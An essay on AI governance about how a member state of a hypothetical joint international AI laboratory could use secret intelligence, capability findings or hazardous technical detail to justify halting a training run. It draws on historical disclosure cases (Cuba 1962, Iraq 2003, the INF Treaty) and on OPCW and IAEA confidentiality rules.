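# Using secret or hazardous evidence to justify halting work at a joint AI laboratory

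## Why the evidence for a halt may be impossible to show

A joint AI laboratory is a project in which several states own and govern the development of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The members pool money, computing power and researchers, and share the results. A halt stops some of that work, most obviously a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. A halt right is a rule that lets a member order or formally request a halt.

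The state that asks for a halt (the halting member) has to persuade governments that have paid for the work and want it to continue (the opposing members), but it may have evidence it cannot safely show them, including its best evidence. The evidence may have come from a spy, or it may amount to instructions for doing what the state fears. No joint laboratory has yet had to deal with this, so most of the guidance comes from chemical weapons inspectors, courts that hear secret evidence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

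### Partners who are also rivals

Detailed proposals for such a laboratory are only a few years old. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) described a single, highly secure facility with a world monopoly on building advanced AI and ways to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. They suggested that the United States and China might champion it. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, discussed a "joint international AI laboratory" as a response to the risks of highly advanced systems.

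Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a more concrete blueprint. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. All data centres, including its own, would have kill switches accessible to the leadership of all the founding members. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a right to halt work, although the wording leaves it unclear whether one government could use a switch alone.

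Forethought wants the switches to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. For the same reason, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought proposes these precautions even for a project among close allies, five of which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. It would also encourage China to join, though not as a founder.

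States would join to share the cost, and because a share of control is better than none. But whoever ended up with the finished system alone would gain far more, and every member would know it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* offers a hopeful precedent in Intelsat, through which states jointly ran the global satellite communications network, with votes in proportion to each state's use of it. The comparison is limited because a model is a file that someone could copy and take home, unlike a satellite network.

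No laboratory with rival powers as members and a right to halt work is in operation, and no government has announced negotiations to create one. The closest real project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It starts with more than €1 billion and is planned as a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. Its legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI therefore has no track record yet, and its members are much friendlier with each other than the rival powers that would make a halt difficult.

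Governments have put more effort into oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body to verify compliance and to convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Such a body would supervise laboratories it did not own, but it would have much the same trouble with secret evidence.

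### Three kinds of evidence

The most familiar kind of evidence that may be impossible to show is intelligence about a member's hidden work. Suppose one member's intelligence service intercepts messages showing that another member is training a model in an undeclared data centre, using methods that its researchers brought home from the joint laboratory. The first state wants the joint work stopped because each new result helps the hidden programme. But if it released a transcript of the messages, the rival would learn which channel to stop using. The state needs to protect its "sources and methods", the people, devices and techniques by which it obtained the intelligence. Evidence like this would probably be common under any serious AI agreement. In the draft treaty of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nations check one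 another's compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes.

A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous. It can arise without anyone cheating. Suppose a member's testers discover that a half-trained model can break into the control systems of power stations. The testers used their own country's equipment, and their full report lists the weak points in its grid and the prompts that led the model to them.

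Existing texts give little help when the evidence for a halt cannot be shown. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require states to report "insights about dangerous capabilities", but the article that creates this duty does not provide for keeping the reports secret. In Paris in November 2026, six governments and a group of companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). That commitment does not cover sensitive findings, which would often be the evidence for a halt.

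Hazardous technical detail is knowledge that would itself help someone cause harm or build a dangerous system. In the facility Hausenloy and colleagues imagine, for example, researchers trying to make AI safer might learn how to get the same ability from a smaller model. Anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models could get a far more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted the facility to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries.

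Evidence for a halt could also be impossible to show because it would reveal how to evade inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes research that "threatens the verification system" among the things an agreement might prohibit. A member that had worked out how to disguise a training run would have good reason to want work paused until inspectors could detect the disguise, and equally good reason not to circulate the method.

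### The disclosure dilemma

States held back evidence of this sort long before AI. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, begins with cases where this silence seems puzzling. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries prevent and punish the programme, but they said nothing. In the 1990s the United States helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, then refused to share what it knew about top leaders' links to the atrocities. The lead prosecutor soon complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments.

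A state with secret evidence about a suspected violation faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma. By revealing the evidence, the state can gain incrimination benefits, the political gains from proving that a rival broke the rules or from clearing itself or a friend. It also risks adaptation costs, the harm done when others learn of the evidence and change their behaviour. The target might switch telephones, move a facility out of a satellite's view, or arrest the informant. The United States experienced both effects in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Its photographs of Soviet missiles won President Kennedy support at home and damaged Soviet credibility. But the CIA complained in a memorandum the following year that the Soviets now "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

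A state faces a dilemma only if it has reason both to reveal its evidence and to keep it secret. It has no reason to reveal evidence that would embarrass only itself or its friends. It loses little by publishing if its target already knows about the satellite that collected the evidence, or cannot afford to move the facility underground.

Removing the sensitive details before publication often leaves only a bare assertion from an interested party. Telling only trusted allies keeps the evidence secret but doesn't reach the others who need to be convinced. Carnegie and Carson illustrate this with the IAEA's Board of Governors, where the United States might trust the United Kingdom and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

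One proposed solution is for a state with sensitive evidence to give it to a few officials at an international body, who store it securely. The body's experts compare the evidence with what they have from other sources and, if the body has inspectors, can use it as a tip for new inspections. The body then gives all its members its conclusions but keeps the evidence to itself. If this works, the state gets much of the benefit of publication with a fraction of the harm.

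The body must be able to keep secrets, and members must regard its assessments as technical and unbiased, because the state that supplies the evidence almost always has a stake in the outcome. A record of rejecting bad information helps build that trust, as does care over the nationality of the staff. Secrecy does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used the systems anyway because almost everybody else stayed out. States share evidence when the benefit exceeds the expected harm, so the body only has to reduce that harm far enough.

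The nuclear record gives the theory some support. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it strengthened its protections. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that national agencies are better at finding the first signs of clandestine work, while an international organisation has the legitimacy to investigate. He judged sharing intelligence risky for both but critical to verification.

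Even with a vault for secret evidence, states still choose what to put in it. They have strong reasons to leave out anything that incriminates their allies, and outsiders usually cannot tell what is missing. In a joint laboratory, halt requests would therefore reflect disputes between members as well as the dangers of the work.

### What changes inside a joint laboratory

Carnegie and Carson drew their cases from nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade and investment. In these cases, one party typically knows about another's conduct that the rest cannot easily observe. In a joint laboratory, the members already share the model, and staff can run a disputed test on the laboratory's own computers. This makes a finding about the model's capabilities much easier to confirm than a spy's report. But the opposing members also have access to the model, and may lack only the knowledge of how to bring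 out the dangerous behaviour. Telling them to look for an ability to attack power stations gives them much of that knowledge.

There may also be no violator. Strictly, incrimination benefits come from proving that somebody broke a rule or from answering the charge. But a member with a capability finding may want to stop a training run that every member, itself included, approved. The benefit it seeks is the halt itself. The theory still applies with a small change of wording, but the politics are different, because the opposing members have done nothing wrong and may reasonably resent the delay.

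If there is a violator, it may sit on the body that decides whether to halt work. In the IAEA example, the United States has to persuade Ghana and Estonia, which are bystanders, but a project with nine founders has few bystanders. Under Forethought's plan, every country with more than 1% of the investment has a seat on the board, so a state with a hidden programme could hear the case against it and then vote. If that state were the United States, it would have a majority by itself on any ordinary decision. Unbiased experts would also be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier training work for the members or their companies.

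The biggest difference is who gets hurt. When targets adapt to disclosed intelligence, the harm falls mainly on the state that disclosed it. That state may decide that winning the argument is worth losing an informant or a satellite's cover, which are at least its own assets. Hazardous technical detail can injure people in countries that had no part in the decision, so the owner's willingness to disclose it is little evidence that disclosure is wise.

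Evidence that reveals how to build a stronger model also leaves no tolerance for leaks. A vault that three or four capable intelligence services can penetrate may still be good enough for an ordinary secret, but those services may work for the states best placed to use such a method. Although a government can replace a compromised source at great expense, it cannot make a rival's engineers forget a technique. Even a well-run vault may therefore have too many readers for the most dangerous details.

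### Secrecy, credibility, fairness and speed

A procedure for handling such evidence has to provide secrecy, credibility, fairness to the opposing members, and speed. Each of these aims makes the others harder to achieve.

Evidence is easier to keep secret when few people see it, but the other side is more likely to believe it if people it trusts have examined it. If only the halting member's allies examine intercepted messages, the source stays safe, but the rival's friends dismiss the verdict. Including an expert from the rival state would give the verdict weight but could lead to the loss of the source within a week. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged a version of this conflict, conceding that including more countries might directly reduce security. They proposed letting many states take part in the moratorium but only a few in the most advanced research. That protects the research,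 but most members would have to trust those few states whenever a halt depends on what the research found.

A fair process must reach a trustworthy verdict and also let a member that opposes the halt respond to the evidence. A government accused of running a hidden data centre cannot show that the building is a warehouse unless it knows which building is meant. But if the evidence is a satellite image, naming the building reveals where the satellite was looking.

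Time is also a problem, because a training run continues while experts review the evidence. Miotti's draft treaty would have states rehearse stopping a run before it crosses a computing limit or immediately afterwards, which leaves too little time for a careful review of contested intelligence. The members could stop first and check later. That would protect them if the danger is real, but it would also give any member an easy way to stall the project whenever delay suits it, and after several false alarms the others would be slow to believe a true one. Checking first has a drawback too, since a review could easily take a few months, and Forethought expects that even pauses of that length would be worth a great deal when progress is very rapid.

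## Sorting the evidence and writing a version every member may read

Usually only part of a piece of evidence is secret. A government that reads a rival's messages, for example, can often say that it suspects a hidden training run, as long as nobody learns which messages it read. So before the halting member hands anything over, it can identify the parts of each item that are safe to share. Those parts can go into an open summary that every member may read. The full evidence goes into a sealed file that only named people see.

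### Taking an item apart

An item of evidence has a conclusion, some supporting facts, and a source or method. The conclusion is what the halting member wants the others to believe. The supporting facts are the reasons to believe it, including anything another party could check. The source or method is how the halting member found out. Intelligence services do something similar when they "scrub" a report, which Carnegie and Carson describe as removing the details of sources and methods before sharing it. The three invented cases introduced earlier, with a few details added, would split like this:

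| Item | Conclusion | Supporting facts | Source or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A member is training a frontier model in an undeclared data centre | The site, its electricity use, the date the run began | Intercepted messages between two engineers |
| Capability finding | The half-trained model can break into the control systems of power stations | Success in 14 of 20 trials; the make of the equipment and its weak points | The prompts and software tools that the testers gave the model |
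| Hazardous technical detail | A small model can match the abilities of a far larger one | Test scores before and after; the computing power used | The training recipe |

For each entry, the halting member asks what a rival would learn from it, whether the rival could act on it, and whether the rival already knows it. The member should assume a well-informed reader, because the rival may belong to the laboratory and receive the summary too.

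In the intelligence case, the rival already knows that it has a hidden data centre. Publishing the conclusion would reveal only that somebody else suspects it, which might lead the rival to take more care. The site and the electricity use are also fairly safe to publish, since a satellite, a power company or an informant could have supplied them. The start date is riskier. If only the two engineers ever discussed it, publishing it would reveal that their conversation was intercepted. The halting member could write "this year" instead, or look for the date in a less sensitive source.

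With the capability finding, more of the danger lies in the supporting facts. The success rate would be of almost no use to an attacker, and it is probably the most persuasive number in the file. The make of the equipment and its weak points would help anyone who wanted to attack the halting member's grid, at least until engineers repair the faults. After the repairs, these details might be safe to release, so the halting member should ask the three questions again as circumstances change. The prompts have to stay sealed for longer, because an opposing member with access to the same model could use them to reproduce the result the same day.

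The technical detail can hardly be separated into parts that are safe to share and parts that are not. Withholding the method is easy, but the conclusion is dangerous by itself, because a competent laboratory that knew a small model could do this would start looking for the method. The test scores would show how much there was to gain, and the computing figure would show how little computing it took. A summary might have to say only that "research on this project has produced a result that would be dangerous if it spread", which is a poor basis for asking other governments to give up work they have paid for.

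### Dangerous details and dangerous ideas

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave useful terms for this difference. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* remains even without the specifics. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be enough to guide a suitably prepared developer. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

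Scrubbing a report deals well with data hazards, since someone can delete a sequence or a prompt and keep the rest. It does little about idea hazards, because the idea is usually what the member halting the work needs the others to accept.

Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find an effective one, and a defender who voices concern about one of them can shorten that search.

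Even the sentence "we found a dangerous capability in this model" can help a rival's testers find that capability. Without it, they might have had several models to examine and hundreds of abilities to try, with no assurance of finding any. Now they know that at least one search will succeed, and on a model their own government partly owns. They can tell roughly which saved version to examine from the date of the halt request. They may also guess the subject from who is asking, if the halting member's testers are known for their work on cyberattacks. Bostrom calls this a *signalling hazard*, in which an action reveals some hidden quality of the person who takes it.

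Withholding evidence can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a member that normally publishes its test results in full submits the results of one test entirely blacked out, the others will know which test to repeat.

The time such a hint would save is uncertain and surely varies. Every serious developer already assumes that frontier models can help with hacking, so a general warning about hacking does little harm. A warning about an ability nobody had thought to test for could do a great deal. The laboratory can reduce the damage by restricting access to the model before the summary goes out. It could also require every halt request to use the same form, with the same headings and level of detail, so that a blank space on the form no longer stands out.

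### Writing the summary

Writing the members' version from scratch is probably safer than deleting the secrets from the full report, because the order of the remaining points, a distinctive phrase or the length of a gap may reveal the source. The writer begins with the decision the members have to make, states the conclusion that bears on it, and then adds supporting facts one at a time, starting with the least revealing, until a sceptical reader would have something to test.

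Where a fact is too revealing, a vaguer one may serve: a region for a set of coordinates, "more than half" for an exact score. Sometimes the same fact is available from a harmless source, such as commercial satellite pictures or the laboratory's own computer logs. The writer should also state how confident the halting member is and what kinds of material it has held back, since readers who discover an omission for themselves will wonder what else is missing. For the power-station finding, an invented summary might read:

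> In March, our testers gave the half-trained model access to copies of industrial control equipment. It took control of the equipment in 14 of 20 trials without expert help. The previous model succeeded once. We have withheld the make of the equipment and the prompts because both would help an attacker. We ask the laboratory to stop the training run until members' experts have examined the full results.

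Two people who did not help write the draft should then read it. One plays the rival and tries to identify the source or reproduce the finding. The other plays an opposing member and lists the claims such a member could check. The draft needs more work if the first reader succeeds or the second finds no claims to list.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why a well-written summary may still fail. The first is that the deleted details are often the ones that made the disclosure useful. In their example, a state tells peacekeepers that a ceasefire has been broken without giving details. The peacekeepers cannot confirm the claim or gather their own evidence because they do not know where to go. Courts have the same problem, and some require the summary given to an accused person to include certain minimum information.

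The other reason is political, because readers know that the disclosing state has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thought a recipient who knows nothing of the source could reasonably "suspect that they are being manipulated". They also describe a trade dispute in which South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipbuilders' costs, saying that rivals would benefit. The EU could not tell whether the figures were sensitive or just damning. Members who want to continue will have much the same doubt about a member that halts work but withholds its best evidence.

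The two failures need different remedies. More facts will help a reader who trusts the halting member but cannot test its claim. A reader who thinks the member is lying may not be helped by more facts and needs to hear from someone else.

### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane took 928 photographs of Cuba, in which analysts found Soviet missiles. CIA officers carried the pictures to allied capitals. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, Sherman Kent (1972), one of the officers, collected their accounts of how people reacted.

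Some of the leaders barely needed the evidence. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the photographs for a few seconds and said that if President Kennedy was convinced, that was good enough for him. Charles de Gaulle at first declined to see them, reasoning that Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy to deliver false information. The pictures mattered more to people with doubts. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, had feared that the Americans were passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. The photographs visibly shook him, and he admitted that he had been wrong.

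Almost all British newspapers were sceptical on the morning after Kennedy's speech, and some brought up past American intelligence failures. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer in London, showed journalists the photographs that afternoon and thought they left convinced. He was not a neutral judge, but the friendly questions he reported suggest he was right. The published versions of the photographs left out where the sites were and how many the Americans had found. The Soviets knew where their own missiles were, but a full count would have told them which ones the plane had missed.

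That was a sensible cut, yet the CIA concluded that the disclosures had done serious damage. In March 1963 its director circulated a damage assessment, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, which found that American collection ability "has been impaired by these disclosures". The Soviets had shot down a U-2 in 1960, so they already knew the plane existed. In the other memorandum from that month, where it complained about mistakes the Soviets would now avoid, the CIA blamed disclosures about the whole process, from collection and analysis to the part intelligence played in policy. Much of that had little to do with convincing anyone that the missiles were there.

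Control over the releases was also loose. A CIA memorandum of 3 November 1962 records that a meeting on 23 October had left disclosure of the photographs to the director's discretion. That same day, Cooper had permission to show them on British television. He and the embassy decided to give newspapers copies too, and he told headquarters afterwards. A halting member under pressure to persuade could easily release more than was approved, so somebody should set the limits of the summary before the argument starts.

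### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, argued to the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs of suspected weapons sites and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American and British forces invaded the following month. The inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

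All the detail made the case look stronger than it was. The claims about mobile laboratories came chiefly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account reached the Americans through German intelligence and who later admitted to inventing it. The Council could not judge his honesty from a drawing of a laboratory on a lorry. It needed to know who he was, who had questioned him and how much else depended on him, but this information belonged to the source column, which the Council did not see.

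Outsiders were able to test one of Powell's claims. He said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed about their purpose. The claim could be checked because the tubes had known dimensions and IAEA inspectors were in Iraq. On 7 March the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The war still began about two weeks later, but checking this one claim revealed more about whether the case was sound than all the vivid material did.

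A halt request could go wrong in the same way. A frightening transcript of a model planning an attack would make a strong impression on ministers, but they would need to know how many attempts the testers needed to produce it and whether anyone else had repeated the test. The summary can usually include both facts safely.

In an article on the site Good Authority, Carnegie and Carson argue that the trade-off between credibility and secrecy is especially severe for a government that has recently made misleading claims, citing Iraq as an example. Such a government has to reveal more to be believed, so it loses more sources each time.

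### The 9M729 missile, 2014–2018

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists what Washington released over the next four years. *NATO's Stance in the INF Treaty Crisis*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), tracks the wording America's allies used.

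| Date | What the United States made public | What NATO members said together |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia has broken the treaty; no description of the missile and no evidence | General calls for Russia to comply |
| 2015–2016 | The weapon meets the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile | The same |
| 2017 | The kinds of information given privately to Russia; in December, the missile's Russian name | In December, that a Russian missile "raises serious concerns" |
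| July 2018 | Little more | Russia is probably in violation |
| 30 November 2018 | How Russia combined two sets of tests to disguise the missile | On 4 December, that Russia is in material breach |

In *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*, Pifer and Meier (2018) attribute the early silence to the protection of sources and methods, but some of it is hard to explain that way. By 2017 the United States had given Russia the names of the companies that built the missile, the designation of its launcher vehicle and the coordinates of the tests. Withholding those details from the public could not hide them from Russia, although publishing them might have revealed something to other countries under American surveillance. Russia maintained that it could not tell which missile the Americans meant, and acknowledged the 9M729 only after the United States published its name.

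The disclosure of November 2018 is a good model for a summary. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) called it the most detailed so far. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the reasoning in a briefing, which his office published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty let a country test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. Anyone can follow this argument without learning how the Americans tracked the flights, and Russia learned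 little from it because it had carried out the tests itself.

Outsiders still had to take the facts on trust. The statement did not prove that both sets of tests used the same missile, and Russia insisted that the 9M729 flew less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister. American officials stayed away, objecting that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile could fly.

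Only four days after Coats's statement went online, NATO's foreign ministers declared that they "strongly support" the American finding, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*. The public summary was not the only thing that could have persuaded them. Coats had also gone to Brussels that week to brief allied officials in person, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). And President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, which gave the allies a reason to show unity.

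Thin evidence was not the only cause of the delay. Kubiak (2018), in *The INF Treaty*, reports that some European governments at first found the American evidence unconvincing, and that winning the allies over took more than three years. But PISM suggests that many of them also feared encouraging an American military response. Opposing members of a joint laboratory would have similarly mixed motives, and a member that demands more evidence may be politely refusing to act on any.

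The Dutch government's statements show that a summary can be useful evidence even when it gives very little detail. In a letter to parliament a week before the NATO declaration, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), ministers said that the Netherlands could independently confirm the violation. Members of parliament asked what kind of intelligence this rested on and how far the missile could fly. The ministers answered, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2019), that the kind of intelligence was classified and that the range was "substantially" more than 500 kilometres. They did say that they had used their own intelligence as well as their partners'. This made the Netherlands a partly separate source, which was more useful to a doubtful ally than another statement from the United States.

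The whole process took more than four years. A training run would be over long before then, so a member that halts work would have to produce its equivalent of the Coats statement at the start.

### Too little and too much

One sign that a summary is too thin is that its text would fit any accusation. "Testing has revealed an unacceptable risk", for example, could be written about any model. Another is that the accused can answer only with a flat denial. Good Authority recounts that in 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had carried out nuclear tests but gave no details. The Russian foreign ministry called the charge a "crude provocation", and nobody outside the two governments learned anything from the exchange. A third sign is that the summary persuades only members who would have taken the halting member's word anyway, as Macmillan took Kennedy's.

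Adding raw evidence does not always help. The same week, the United States released a video that appeared to show Iranians removing an unexploded mine from an oil tanker. Even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and no other evidence supported them.

A summary contains too much if it includes a fact that only a handful of people could have known, or if it explains the halting member's methods when the other members only need its findings. If the summary describes a capability, the halting member can test it more directly. It can give the draft to a few of its own engineers who have not seen the sealed file, let them use the model for a week, and see whether they find the capability faster than a second team working without the draft. If they do, the draft would probably help a rival's engineers too.

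The worst drafts reveal dangerous information and still fail to persuade. For example, a rival who reads "This model can disable power stations" learns which model and which target to focus on, but an honest sceptic has no reason to believe the claim, because it comes without a success rate, a comparison or any account of the test.

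## Setting up an office that can keep the evidence secret

In a joint laboratory, the receiving office, a part of the secretariat, would store the sealed file and control who reads it. Its staff would probably come from most of the member states, perhaps including the state that the evidence accuses. A member that halts work will want to know the office's rules before handing anything over.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably offers the fullest public model. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, where they could easily learn a company's production process or an army's unrelated secrets. To make these visits acceptable, the Convention includes a 23-paragraph *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW (2017) gives the details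 in a policy of more than sixty pages, which dates from 1997 and has since been revised by its members.

### From the plant to the vault

The OPCW's rules first limit what it collects. It may ask only for the minimum it needs to do its job, and inspectors may not record what they learn by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. Photographs and plans that matter only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind so that they don't carry out a trade secret. A receiving office could likewise refuse material that nobody needs to decide whether to halt work. Experts checking whether a model can hack into power stations need the prompts and the test logs, but they can probably do without the name of the electricity company.

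Someone then has to decide how sensitive each item is. The OPCW uses three levels. Information is "restricted" if disclosing it would harm the interests of a member, a company or the Convention, "protected" if disclosure may cause substantial damage, and "highly protected" if it would cause serious damage, for example to national security. Inspectors who find an unmarked sensitive item treat it as highly protected until the state concerned decides otherwise. A new document must carry at least the highest marking of any of its sources, and a higher one if the combination reveals more. A receiving office would need that last rule, because an expert's note comparing an intercept with the laboratory's computer logs could reveal more than either does alone.

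The marking governs how staff handle a document, but a person may read it only if they need to know its contents, whatever their rank. Under the Annex, the written description of each secretariat post sets out what confidential information, if any, its holder needs. For highly protected material, staff also need written permission in each case. The secretariat logs every reader, with the date and time. Copying a highly protected document normally requires a senior colleague's recorded consent, and each copy has a number. Where possible, files about a plant carry a code instead of its name. A separate oversight office audits the system, so the people who run it do not check their own work.

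The secretariat must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to read confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements covering their employment and the five years after it. Another paragraph of the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave and sets no time limit, so the duty outlasts the signed agreement. For a joint laboratory, it would make more sense to set the term item by item, because a training technique may be common knowledge within two years, while an informant in a rival's ministry may be in danger for life.

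An OPCW inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and if necessary the secretariat must process it into "less sensitive forms" before sending it to other members. This is much like writing an open summary, except that the secretariat does it. Giving information to anyone outside the OPCW and its member governments counts as a release, and the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can propose conditions for it. Recipients might be allowed to see a document only during a meeting or only on a screen, or might have to return it afterwards. Experts could read a sealed file on the same terms.

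### After a leak

The Director-General must investigate when there is good reason to think someone has broken the confidentiality rules, or when a member state alleges a breach. People directly involved receive the full report, and any member state may ask for a version without the confidential details. A receiving office would need both versions, because an accurate account of what leaked can easily reveal it to more people.

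Staff who break the rules face disciplinary action, and former staff can lose financial entitlements. International officials normally have immunity from national courts for their official work, but the Director-General can waive it after a serious breach. A government must still be willing to prosecute, so the waiver may achieve nothing if the culprit has gone home to the state that benefited from the leak.

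The organisation itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. A joint laboratory would probably want the same protection, because no ordinary budget could cover the loss of an intelligence network. But the halting member would then bear the whole loss from somebody else's carelessness. Giving that member the right to take back its remaining files after a breach would partly remedy this.

The Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes between a member state and the organisation over a breach. Its 20 members, four from each of five regions, are chosen from government nominees but serve as individuals. They try mediation first. If that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations, although two states in a dispute can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision. A state that steals a file therefore risks an investigation and some embarrassment, but little more under these procedures.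 The members of a joint laboratory could threaten a stronger penalty, such as suspending the offender's access to new models or to the shared computers.

### Rules that protect the wrong state

Suppose the member halting work hands over intercepted messages about a rival's hidden data centre to an office that has copied the OPCW Annex word for word.

The halting member could not be sure that the messages would be treated as confidential. To mark information as confidential under the Annex, a state must be both its source and the state "to which the information refers", but these messages refer to the rival. The Director-General could still protect them on the ground that disclosure would damage the rival or the working of the agreement, but damage to the halting member is not a listed ground.

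The office would have to give the rival 30 days' notice before clearing an analyst to read the messages. The rival would then know that the office had information about its territory, and would have a month to empty the building.

Under the Annex, the organisation may release any information with the consent of the state to which it refers. If the rival agreed, the organisation could therefore publish messages that the halting member had intercepted, and the halting member would have no say. If inspectors then visited the data centre, the rival would also receive their report before anyone had removed the sensitive parts.

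These rules suit chemical weapons because a government that opens its factories to foreigners needs to control what they take away, and most of what the OPCW holds is information of that kind. But a member that halts work at the AI laboratory needs protection for information about somebody else.

The 2017 policy partly achieves this. A state that supplies confidential information chooses its marking, and nobody may lower the marking without that state's written consent. One paragraph on releases also requires the supplying state's written consent, but another paragraph in the same part allows a release "without further consultation" if the state the information refers to agrees. A halting member's lawyers would want to know which paragraph prevails. When a member asks for confidential information for a special purpose, such as settling a dispute, the policy calls for the agreement of any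 state that supplied the information or to which it refers. On the most natural reading, both must agree, so the accused state would hear about the evidence and could keep it from everyone else.

A joint laboratory could keep most of the Annex if it changed these clauses:

| Rule in the Annex | Problem for a halting member | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| A state may mark information that comes from it and refers to it | The evidence refers to another state | Let the supplier mark it, whoever it concerns |
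| The Director-General considers damage to the state the information refers to | The loss of a source does not count | Count damage to the supplier, and to the public if the file contains hazardous technical detail |
| The state referred to can consent to release | The accused state could have the evidence published | Require the supplier's written consent |
| The state concerned receives 30 days' notice of each clearance | The notice warns the accused state | Clear a small standing group in advance to read files about any member |
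| The inspected state receives the unedited report | The accused state sees everything | Give the unedited report only to named readers |
| All members routinely receive the data they need to judge compliance | A member could demand the sealed file | Limit this right to the open summary and the experts' conclusions |

Clearing readers in advance would preserve the main purpose of the notice rule, which is to let a state know which foreigners may read about its affairs. Every member would see the list of readers before any dispute arose, but nobody would learn when a reader opened a particular file.

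Giving the supplier so much control means that a member requesting a halt could use secrecy to hide the weak parts of its case, such as a second intercept that contradicts the first. The OPCW policy addresses the opposite abuse by forbidding states to mark information confidential to conceal their own violations. A laboratory could add a rule that no member may use a confidentiality marking to keep evidence against its own request from the experts who check it.

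### Who may pass the evidence on

The IAEA's duty of confidentiality is stated more briefly and is in one respect broader. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for its safeguards agreements with individual states, obliges the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information". The duty covers anything the agency learns while carrying out the agreement, apparently no matter who supplied it. The paragraph also bars the agency from passing this information on, except to staff who need it for their work and, as far as necessary, to its Board of Governors.

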